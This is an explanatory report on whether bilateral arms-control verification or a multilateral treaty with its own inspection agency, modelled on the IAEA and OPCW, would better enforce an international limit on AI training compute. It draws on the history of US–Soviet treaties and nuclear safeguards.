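# Bilateral arms control or a multilateral treaty with its own agency: which structure suits a global limit on AI development?

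## What are the two kinds of agreement, and what would a limit on AI have to control?

A global limit on AI development would be an agreement among governments to stop anyone on their territory from building AI systems beyond an agreed size or ability. No such agreement exists. People who want one mostly fear that systems far more capable than humans would escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction, though some worry more about wars, mass unemployment or new biological weapons. Others oppose it because it would give up useful technology, give governments new surveillance powers and end the United States' lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) grant that these are real drawbacks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but still argue for a halt.

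Arms control offers two established models. One is the bilateral agreement, which binds only two states. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, used it to cap their nuclear arsenals. They bargained directly, and each checked the other's compliance itself. Under some of the treaties they used only satellites and presumably spies, as Baker recounts in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), and under others they also sent inspectors. Diplomats from the two parties met in a consultative commission to settle questions about compliance, and the commission had no inspectors of its own.

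The other model is the multilateral treaty, which sets general obligations for many states and usually lets any state join. The nuclear and chemical weapons treaties of this kind each rely on a standing international agency with its own staff and budget. Most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, chiefly under the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to look for banned chemicals and oversees the destruction of old stockpiles. Inspectors work for these agencies, not for a rival government.

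Lawyers and politicians often choose between the models by instinct. Blum (2008), in *Bilateralism, Multilateralism, and the Architecture of International Law*, describes universalists who favour multilateral treaties and their organisations, and defenders of national sovereignty who will accept a bilateral deal at most. She thinks both camps assume too much about how the two forms work in practice. Bilateral treaties are far more common. The United Nations' register listed about 50,000 of them in 2007, against some 3,500 treaties meant for all states, and Blum estimates that the register held only a third of all bilateral treaties. A treaty open to all states may also attract few of them. The 1979 agreement on the Moon had 13 parties when she wrote.

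### Two choices that usually come as one

Negotiators can decide separately how many states take part and whether a standing agency checks compliance, though the familiar contrast between bilateral arms control and a multilateral treaty with its own agency combines the two decisions. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal treat these as distinct features of any international institution, which they call "membership" and "centralization". By centralization they mean that a single body performs some important task, which may be as modest as collecting figures and need not include punishing anyone. They note that most bilateral treaties have no formal organisation. This is probably why the two decisions look like one, but all four combinations exist.

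| | No standing agency | Standing agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Two parties** | SALT I (1972), between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side watched the other by satellite. | ABACC (1991), set up by Argentina and Brazil. A joint agency inspects nuclear sites in both countries. |
| **Many parties** | Biological Weapons Convention. Members consult one another and share information voluntarily. | Chemical Weapons Convention (in force since 1997). OPCW inspectors check the member states. |

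SALT I, a bilateral agreement without its own agency, froze the number of long-range missile launchers and relied on satellites rather than on-site inspectors to check compliance, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022). The Chemical Weapons Convention, with 193 members, is the standard example of a multilateral treaty with its own agency, the OPCW. Two other agreements combine these features differently. ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, serves only two countries but has a secretariat and a staff of inspectors, whom those countries supply. The Biological Weapons Convention is multilateral but has neither a formal inspection process nor a central body like the OPCW, as Wasil, Barnett and colleagues explain in *Governing dual-use technologies*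 (2024).

So a deal between the United States and China could have its own inspectorate, and a treaty open to every state could leave all the checking to its members. Real agreements also don't always fit neatly into these four categories. The 1991 START I treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years without an agency to run them, while the NPT relies on the IAEA, which a separate treaty had already created. An agency that checks compliance may not be able to punish violations. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but only the Council and individual states can act on the report.

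### What checking involves

Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations, and judging that evidence. It usually starts with a declaration, in which each state lists what it has and where. Verifiers then have to confirm that the declared sites hold what the state listed and are used only as the agreement permits. They also have to find out whether the state is hiding other sites. Baker finds that hidden sites caused far more trouble in the nuclear case. Under its older system, the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

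National technical means (NTM) are a state's own tools for monitoring from a distance, such as satellites and signals interception. An on-site inspection is a visit to a facility by foreign or international inspectors, under rules the parties have agreed. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that another party finds suspicious, whether or not the site has been declared. Safeguards are the combination of accounting, cameras, seals and inspections that the IAEA uses to make sure nuclear material stays out of weapons.

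All of these could be used in an AI agreement, though some would work better than others. The largest data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, are hard to hide because of their size and the electricity they draw, so satellites are well suited to monitoring them. But satellites cannot show which computations run inside. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips to determine this, at least at first.

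### What a limit on AI would count

A modern AI model is an enormous set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the parameters by training the model, which means a computer processes huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference. Compute is the computing work that training or inference takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications.

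AI chips are processors built to do vast numbers of these calculations at once. The H100, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, is the common yardstick, and officials can express the power of other chips in "H100-equivalents". Training frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, takes thousands of such chips.

A training threshold is an amount of compute above which an agreement bans the training of a model or requires monitoring. Most proposed limits target large-scale training, largely for practical reasons. Governments would rather limit dangerous abilities directly, but nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Compute is used as a stand-in because developers can estimate it beforehand and inspectors can check it. The chips are also expensive and specialised, and few companies can make them. Baker therefore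 identifies training on very large numbers of specialised chips as comparatively easy to verify. Limits on training also apply before a dangerous model exists. Once it does, a government has to control everyone who runs it, and a developer that has published the model's parameters cannot take them back.

Arms control treaties have long set limits on activities that outsiders could measure. The 1963 test ban exempted underground nuclear explosions because other states had trouble detecting them, and a 1974 US–Soviet treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons.

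Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that argues for a halt, have written out a full draft agreement with numbers in it. They call the numbers best guesses. The three that matter most are these:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a trillion trillion operations.
- Training with more than 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of that, needs approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor it.
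- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s must sit in a declared facility that is open to monitoring.

A further cap of 10²³ FLOP applies to additional training of models that existed before the agreement, since many of those are already publicly available. The ban is strict enough that between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded its threshold by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that August, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the threshold below the level at which they expect danger because they do not know where danger begins and because training methods keep improving. Developers could still train smaller models for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, and the draft allows exemptions for larger ones.

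### Why sixteen chips

The cluster limit exists to make the ban on training hard to evade. Whoever stays outside the monitored facilities has at most 16 H100s in one place, and with so few chips a forbidden training run takes a very long time. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that is standard for such comparisons. NVIDIA itself advertises 1,979 trillion, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the calculations, and without it the speed is half as high, as Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* specification sheet notes. Chips in a real training run also spend much of their time waiting for data, so half of peak speed is a realistic if slightly generous assumption. The sum is then:

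16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

The same cluster reaches the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about fifteen days. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, about a week for this threshold and two years for the higher one, because they assume an 8-bit format in which the chip works twice as fast. Their draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so two years is the safer figure for planning. Under either assumption, a secret project would need years to reach the higher threshold, and its hardware would probably be out of date before it finished.

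Larger clusters are another matter. The following times use the 16-bit speed again and assume that the chips work together without further losses.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the site, as Scher and colleagues judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 8 months | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 23 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 2 days | Probably good |
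| 100,000 | under 6 hours | Very good |

Mid-sized clusters are the difficult case. A hidden cluster of several hundred chips could finish a banned run within months, and intelligence agencies might overlook it because it is so small. The draft would therefore require governments to go through sales records, interview technicians and make owners report their chips, rather than rely on satellites alone. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster above the limit into a declared facility. Factories that make AI chips would also be monitored, so that new chips are not diverted before they reach customers. An evader might still split a run among several small clusters in different places. To make that harder, the draft treats chips as one cluster if fast network links join them, and it limits memory as well as speed.

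The worry with the biggest sites is breakout, in which a state leaves or openly breaks an agreement and races to the forbidden capability before others can respond. Everyone would know where a facility with 100,000 chips was, but if its government expelled the inspectors, the facility could pass the threshold the same day. Passing 10²⁴ FLOP is a long way from building a superintelligence, so other states would have more time than the table suggests, though nobody knows how much more. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips would give a much longer warning time, perhaps a decade, but their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

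### What compute leaves out

A FLOP threshold keeps its meaning only while training methods stay the same, and they have been improving fast. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year, which is a factor of 81 over four years. A model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would then take little more than 10²², and the 16 unmonitored chips that would have needed four years to train it could do so in about eighteen days. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

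A training threshold also does not count inference, the computation a finished model does to answer questions. Developers have learned to get better answers by letting a model compute for longer on each question. A wholly different way of building AI might need few specialised chips.

To deal with improving methods, the draft would restrict research as well as chips. Parties would ban work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would undermine the monitoring, and approved training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques from an official list. This is the most contentious part of the proposal, and its advocates say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Research is also much harder to count than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and would monitor it through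 whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work and interviews with those people.

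## How did the United States and the Soviet Union check each other without an international agency?

The United States and the Soviet Union had no agency to police their nuclear agreements, so each had to judge for itself whether the other was complying, as Podvig and Woolf explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (2019). In 1972 the evidence came from satellites and other remote sensors. By 1988 each side had inspectors living beside one of the other's missile factories, and from 2011 inspectors checked the exact number of warheads on individual missiles.

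| Agreement | In force | What it limited | Foreign inspectors | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers for long-range missiles | None | Standing Consultative Commission |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against long-range missiles | None | Standing Consultative Commission |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Until 2001 | Special Verification Commission |
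| START I | 1994–2009 | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads assigned to each type | Throughout | Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads actually on the missiles | Until 2020 | Bilateral Consultative Commission |

### Counting silos from orbit

SALT I consisted of two agreements that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers (underground silos and submarine tubes). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country's defences against such missiles to two sites, later cut to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

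Neither government would admit foreign inspectors, so both agreements relied on national technical means. Article XII of the ABM Treaty, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* reproduces, contains these rules:

- Each party uses its own technical means to check compliance, in keeping with international law.
- Neither party interferes with the other's means. Blinding a satellite that was monitoring the treaty would therefore be a breach.
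- Neither party deliberately conceals things so as to impede the checking. Existing building and repair practices may continue, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof.

The Interim Agreement repeated these rules. The American delegation, uneasy about concealment, stated for the record that they were particularly important for submarines in dock, according to the documents in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021).

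In effect, the two rivals had agreed to leave each other's spy satellites alone. The text never mentions satellites, and the American government did not publicly acknowledge its photographic ones until 1978. But at a classified museum display in 1972, CIA director Richard Helms called them "the primary means of verification for SALT", according to The Space Review. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, also lists radars that track missiles, antennas that intercept communications, seismographs and underwater sonar as means of verification.

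Negotiators chose limits that suited these tools. A silo takes months to dig and cannot move, and a missile submarine spends a long time in a known shipyard. The Interim Agreement therefore banned work on new silos and left the United States with 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union with about 1,618. The Soviet figure was an American estimate, and the agreement's text contains no number for land-based launchers. At sea, the United States could have up to 710 launchers and the Soviet Union up to 950, but to reach those ceilings each had to dismantle one older launcher for each new one. The two delegations also agreed that neither side would enlarge a silo by more than 10 to 15 per cent, since a larger silo could hold a larger missile.

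SALT I left out missiles on trucks, which were harder to watch than missiles in silos. The Americans had wanted to ban them for that reason, but the Soviets refused. The agreement also left out bombers and, most importantly, warheads. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and critics complained that SALT I had counted silos rather than warheads. The United States could accept fewer launchers because it had more warheads, as the OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's historians, point out. Both sides then went on fitting several warheads to each missile. The Congressional Research Service (1982), which advises the US Congress, estimated that by 1982 each side had about 7,500 warheads on its long-range missiles.

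A training threshold for AI would have the same weakness, because developers keep getting more ability out of each operation.

The Standing Consultative Commission handled doubts about compliance. Either side could raise suspicious activity there and volunteer information, and the delegates agreed on procedures for destroying old launchers. Each country sent a commissioner, an executive officer and a delegation, and the commission could not impose sanctions (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2017). According to the American government's own history of the ABM Treaty, in each case that the United States raised, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the concern, though a dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk lasted for most of the 1980s.

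SALT II, which the two governments signed in 1979, tried to limit missiles that carried several warheads. A preliminary deal at Vladivostok in 1974 had limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads, according to the Aerospace Corporation (2021). The final treaty added lower limits within these. Satellites could not see inside a missile, so the negotiators agreed that once a type of missile had flown a test with several warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but both sides formally kept to its main limits until 1986, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*.

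### Inspectors at the factory gate

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned an entire class of land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because any missile inspectors find after the deadline is a violation. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Each country burned, crushed, blew up or launched its missiles while the other's inspectors watched. The countries did not have to destroy the nuclear warheads, and could remove them and the guidance equipment before destroying a missile.

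Checking began with an exchange of data in which each government listed its missiles and launchers and the sites that held them. Inspectors then tested the lists in several ways:

- In the first months, teams visited the declared sites and compared what they found with the lists.
- Other teams watched the destruction of the missiles and later confirmed that bases and factories had stopped all banned work.
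- For thirteen years each side could also send teams to current and former missile sites at short notice. The quota was 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five.
- Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gate of one factory in the other country.

The American inspectors lived at Votkinsk, a town about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow. The factory there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two missiles looked much alike, so satellite pictures of a container leaving the plant could not show which missile was inside. The inspectors measured vehicles as they came out and later used an X-ray machine on the missile containers. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch outside a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made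 rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Posts like these were expensive for what they revealed, and Krass reports that negotiators soon lost interest in them.

Paul Nitze, a veteran American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that the verification system gave "high confidence, not perfect confidence". The United States aimed to detect any violation large enough to matter militarily in time to respond.

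The inspections were also temporary. They were meant to confirm the removal of the missiles that existed in the 1980s, and they ended on schedule in May 2001, leaving both sides with only their national technical means. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, American inspectors no longer had the right to inspect.

The INF Treaty had a lasting effect on what the two governments would accept. Baker notes that they tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before using them on long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. He finds that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems similarly followed a weaker one.

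### From counting rules to counting warheads

START I, which the two presidents signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined because some of the missiles were on their territory. The treaty kept its bilateral rules even though it now had five parties.

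To count warheads, negotiators extended the method of SALT II. They assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, whatever any particular missile carried. The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, counted as ten. A separate limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles therefore allowed 154 of them:

154 missiles × 10 warheads = 1,540

Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite and calculate the total number of warheads, because the rule assigned a set number to each missile. On-site inspectors checked selected missiles to make sure that none carried more than its assigned number.

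The assigned numbers rested partly on telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. Engineers on the other side can use them to work out how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. A government could hide these facts by encrypting the signal, so START I banned most encryption and required both sides to hand over their recordings. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, considers these rules groundbreaking and thinks New START kept too little of them.

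START I also limited truck-mounted missiles, which SALT I had left out. Russia had to keep them in declared areas and, on request, display some in the open for American satellites. The treaty also allowed about 28 short-notice inspections of the main kinds each year. By the time it expired in 2009, the United States had carried out more than 600 inspections and Russia more than 400.

START I's consultative commission could be flexible. In the 2000s Russia was replacing old missiles that carried many warheads with the Topol-M, which carried one. It wanted to put several warheads on the Topol-M, but the treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type. So in 2007 Russia tested a version with several and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. A new type was supposed to look different enough for inspectors to tell it apart, but the RS-24 was essentially identical to the Topol-M. The commission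 agreed that Russia would paint a distinctive mark on the launcher and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container.

Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have counted as a violation, and perhaps a serious one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have kept. The United States apparently chose not to press the matter. Two governments that wanted the treaty to survive could settle the problem privately with paint. An independent agency with a duty to report violations would probably have found that harder. But the same freedom would let two governments overlook a breach that other countries cared about.

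New START, which took effect on 5 February 2011, changed what the two sides counted. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, and 1,550 deployed warheads. The warhead limit counted the warheads actually on each missile, while each bomber still counted as one warhead. The two governments gave each other fuller information than before about where warheads were deployed, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as a first for an arms control treaty.

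Because inspectors would now check the real number of warheads on a missile, the parties no longer needed telemetry to work out an assigned number, and they exchanged data on only a few test flights a year. Monitoring at the factory also ended. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the plant. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number, so each side could follow it from base to base.

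Twice a year the two governments exchanged full lists of their forces, and between lists they notified each other of changes. They had to send a notification when a bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START*. By February 2023 they had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or nearly six a day. They had also carried out 328 inspections, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Each side could make 18 inspections a year, or 36 between them, which comes to 324 over nine full years, so both used nearly their whole quota until the inspections stopped.

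### One inspection, from announcement to count

Suppose that the United States wanted to check Kozelsk, a base south-west of Moscow where Russia keeps long-range missiles in silos. Under the protocol to New START, the visit would go roughly like this:

1. At least 32 hours before landing, American officials tell Russia that a team is coming to Moscow. They do not name the base.
2. A team of up to ten inspectors lands. Only then does its leader name Kozelsk. The base has about an hour to stop moving missiles and launchers off the site, and Russia has a day to bring the team there.
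3. At the base, Russian officers tell the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carries. The inspectors choose one missile. They can also choose a silo that Russia has declared empty and look inside.
4. Russian crews open the silo of the chosen missile and uncover its front section, after putting a separate cover over each warhead.
5. The inspectors count the covered objects. If Russia has declared four warheads and they see four, the declaration holds for that missile. If there is a fifth object and Russia says it is not nuclear, the inspectors may test it with a radiation detector.
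6. The team writes a report before it leaves. Any disagreement goes into the report, and the consultative commission can take it up.

The covers let inspectors count the warheads but hide their shape, and the inspectors learn nothing about how a warhead works or how powerful it is. They cannot take a warhead apart or use the detector to study one that Russia has already declared. They take no photographs themselves, though they can ask their escorts to photograph something in dispute. They have no access to warheads in storage, which New START did not limit.

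One missile is a small sample, so the value of the method depends on repetition and surprise. Of the 18 yearly inspections, up to ten could be of this kind, at bases for missiles, submarines or bombers. The other eight covered places such as storage depots and test ranges. Assume that Russia secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and that the Americans picked ten missiles a year at random. The chance that every pick missed would be:

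0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

The inspectors would therefore have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile within a year, and 88 per cent within two. If Russia had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance in the first year would be about 10 per cent. These figures are slightly too high because some visits went to bomber bases. Random visits can thus deter large-scale cheating, even though they will often miss small violations. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports that Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the New START talks, made the point about deterrence to the Senate in 2010.

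### How the checking stopped

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and they never resumed them. The United States gave notice of a new inspection in August 2022, six months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia responded by exempting all its facilities from inspection. It argued that American travel and visa restrictions kept its inspectors out, which the United States denied. In November Russia also called off a meeting of the consultative commission.

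The State Department declared Russia in breach of New START in January 2023. On 21 February Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits and go on announcing missile launches. The United States called the suspension legally invalid. To press Russia to return, it withheld its own data in March and most of its notifications from June.

Each side was again monitoring the other from a distance, much as in 1972. According to the Deep Cuts Commission's *The Uncertain Future of New START* (2023), they could still count missiles, launchers and bombers fairly well with satellites and other sensors, but without inspections and notifications they would grow less confident about the number of warheads.

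New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep respecting its main limits while the two sides worked out a replacement. Donald Trump rejected the offer, and his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial from an American group that campaigns for such treaties, blames Trump for not trying to negotiate a successor.

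No treaty now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. In September 2026 Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long, as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable for the dialogue, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

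Some specialists have started to plan for agreements without on-site inspections. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes that countries help each other use remote sensors to verify compliance, which would avoid the intrusive inspections that Russia opposes. Such a deal might well be easier to reach than another New START, but it would again be difficult to tell from orbit how many warheads a missile carries.

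### Conditions that made two-party checking possible

The inspections worked well while they ran. Baker finds that the verification systems of the INF Treaty, START I and New START had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. This record is encouraging, but it partly reflects a weak incentive to cheat. Podvig and Woolf observe that several of the treaties mostly confirmed forces that the two sides would have chosen anyway. They argue that better relations made the INF Treaty and START I possible, rather than the other way round. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, thinks that the influence runs in both directions and that restraint can itself improve relations.

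The two arsenals were also comparable in size. By Perkovich's figures, the American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads and the Soviet one at about 40,000, close enough for a common ceiling to look fair. A third power makes this much harder. American officials believe they must be able to deter Russia and China at once, but Russia and China each see a force large enough to do that as a threat. China also starts from a much smaller arsenal. Trump says its leaders have responded to his requests for restraint by asking whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons.

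The weapons that the treaties limited were large, expensive and slow to build. A silo or a submarine stays in view for years, and inspectors could count even the warheads while they were under covers. Large data centres are like silos in this respect, but the computations inside them are not.

Both governments had superb intelligence services, which they would have paid for even without arms control. Krass notes that Cold War officials treated satellites as free for arms control because the military needed them anyway. The two sides could keep inspections few because these filled gaps in what each already knew. Very few other countries had the means to do this, and the rest would have had to trust what a superpower told them. An AI agreement that relied on this approach would put most of its members in that position.

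Finally, both sides knew that each could destroy the other even after being struck first. President Lyndon Johnson wrote to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967 that a race in missiles and missile defences would bring "colossal costs without substantially enhancing the security" of either people. The ABM Treaty then deliberately kept both countries exposed to attack, so that neither could hope to win a nuclear war by striking first. This mutual vulnerability made small violations tolerable. If Russia had hidden 50 extra warheads under New START, it would have exceeded the limit by about 3 per cent, and the United States could still have retaliated with more than a thousand. Small violations of an AI limit might not be tolerable. If a single secret training run could produce a system that gave its owner a decisive advantage, or that nobody could control, verifiers would have to catch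 the first violation.

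## How does a treaty with its own agency work?

A treaty with a standing agency lets states without their own spy satellites help check compliance. The agency's staff inspects under published rules, and a committee of governments decides how to respond to the findings. The IAEA is the oldest global agency of this kind, and Wasil and colleagues note that it served as the model for the OPCW.

### Who runs the IAEA

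The IAEA opened in 1957, thirteen years before the NPT took effect. Under its founding treaty, the Statute, it was to spread peaceful nuclear technology and make sure that nobody used its help for weapons. The Statute lets the agency "establish and administer safeguards" (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). At first these covered only material and equipment that the agency had supplied or that states had chosen to place under its watch. The NPT then required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

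According to CNN, the agency had 181 member states in December 2025, and 35 of them sit on its Board of Governors, which meets five times a year. Thirteen of the seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. The full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with seats spread across the regions. The Board chooses the director general, who needs two-thirds of its votes and the approval of the full membership.

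Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the Board. The Board is made up of governments, which have their own allies and rivals, and it votes on whether a state has broken its obligations.

Before the IAEA can inspect a country's nuclear facilities, the country must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency as well as join it. These agreements usually follow a standard text from the early 1970s. By mid-2025, 191 states had one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The best-known multilateral inspection system is therefore a large set of mostly two-party contracts, each with the agency as a party, and their terms can vary. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, offer only selected civilian facilities for inspection. India, Israel and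 Pakistan never joined the NPT and accept safeguards on particular items.

### Counting plutonium

Under the usual agreement, a state keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and sends them to the agency. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. About once a year the operator of a plant takes stock, and the inspectors work out whether anything has gone:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

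If a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 50 kg, shipped 60 kg and now holds 82 kg, then 8 kg is missing. The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for one bomb after allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235. Some critics think both figures are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

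Inspectors also have to notice a loss early enough for other governments to act. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that the goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. The goal is three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. An AI limit would need faster detection, since 1,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days.

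Accounting works best when the material comes in pieces. Reactor fuel arrives in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count, and after use the assemblies glow faintly blue in their cooling ponds, which helps show that they are not dummies. Liquids and powders are much harder to account for, because every measurement carries an error. If a plant extracted 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from spent fuel and measured it to within 1 per cent, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had taken any. AI chips would be easier to account for, since each is a separate object with its own serial number.

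Between visits, the agency relies on cameras and on numbered seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. The 2023 figures below come from the IAEA and the 2025 figures from Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections and other site visits | 3,136 | nearly 3,000 |
| Surveillance cameras | 1,376 | nearly 1,400 |
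| Seals verified | 26,000 | over 24,000 |
| Samples collected | 1,165 | nearly 1,000 |
| Commercial satellite images bought | 1,768 | over 2,800 |

In 2023 the safeguards department had 848 staff from 95 countries. It spent €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million from extra contributions. Its work covered 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations. On average, each site cost about €139,000 that year and had someone from the agency present for ten or eleven days, but the actual effort varied widely between sites. About 165 facilities also sent data to the agency remotely.

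### What Iraq hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted inspections of its declared research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year and found the reactor fuel where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly learning to enrich uranium in other buildings of the same complex, and engineers were building larger plants elsewhere.

Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme became known only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council's ceasefire terms gave IAEA inspectors far wider access than any safeguards agreement did. In June, a team photographed trucks leaving a military site with calutrons, which use large magnets to enrich uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September, another team found documents on weapon design, refused to give them back and spent four days surrounded in a car park. Baker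 concludes that Iraq had nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections before the war.

The inspectors had mostly done what their rules required. When governments negotiated the standard agreement, West Germany, Japan and other countries with nuclear industries worried that inspectors would disrupt their plants and steal trade secrets. The agreement therefore limited routine inspections to agreed points inside declared facilities. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to enter an undeclared site. It also had no satellites or spies to help it work out where to look.

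In 1997 the Board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, a second agreement that a state can sign on top of its safeguards agreement. It widens what the agency can learn in several ways:

- The state must also declare uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material.
- Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for another inspection.
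- They can go to places the state has not declared in order to resolve a question or an inconsistency.
- They can wipe surfaces for dust, since a few microscopic particles may reveal that someone has enriched uranium nearby.

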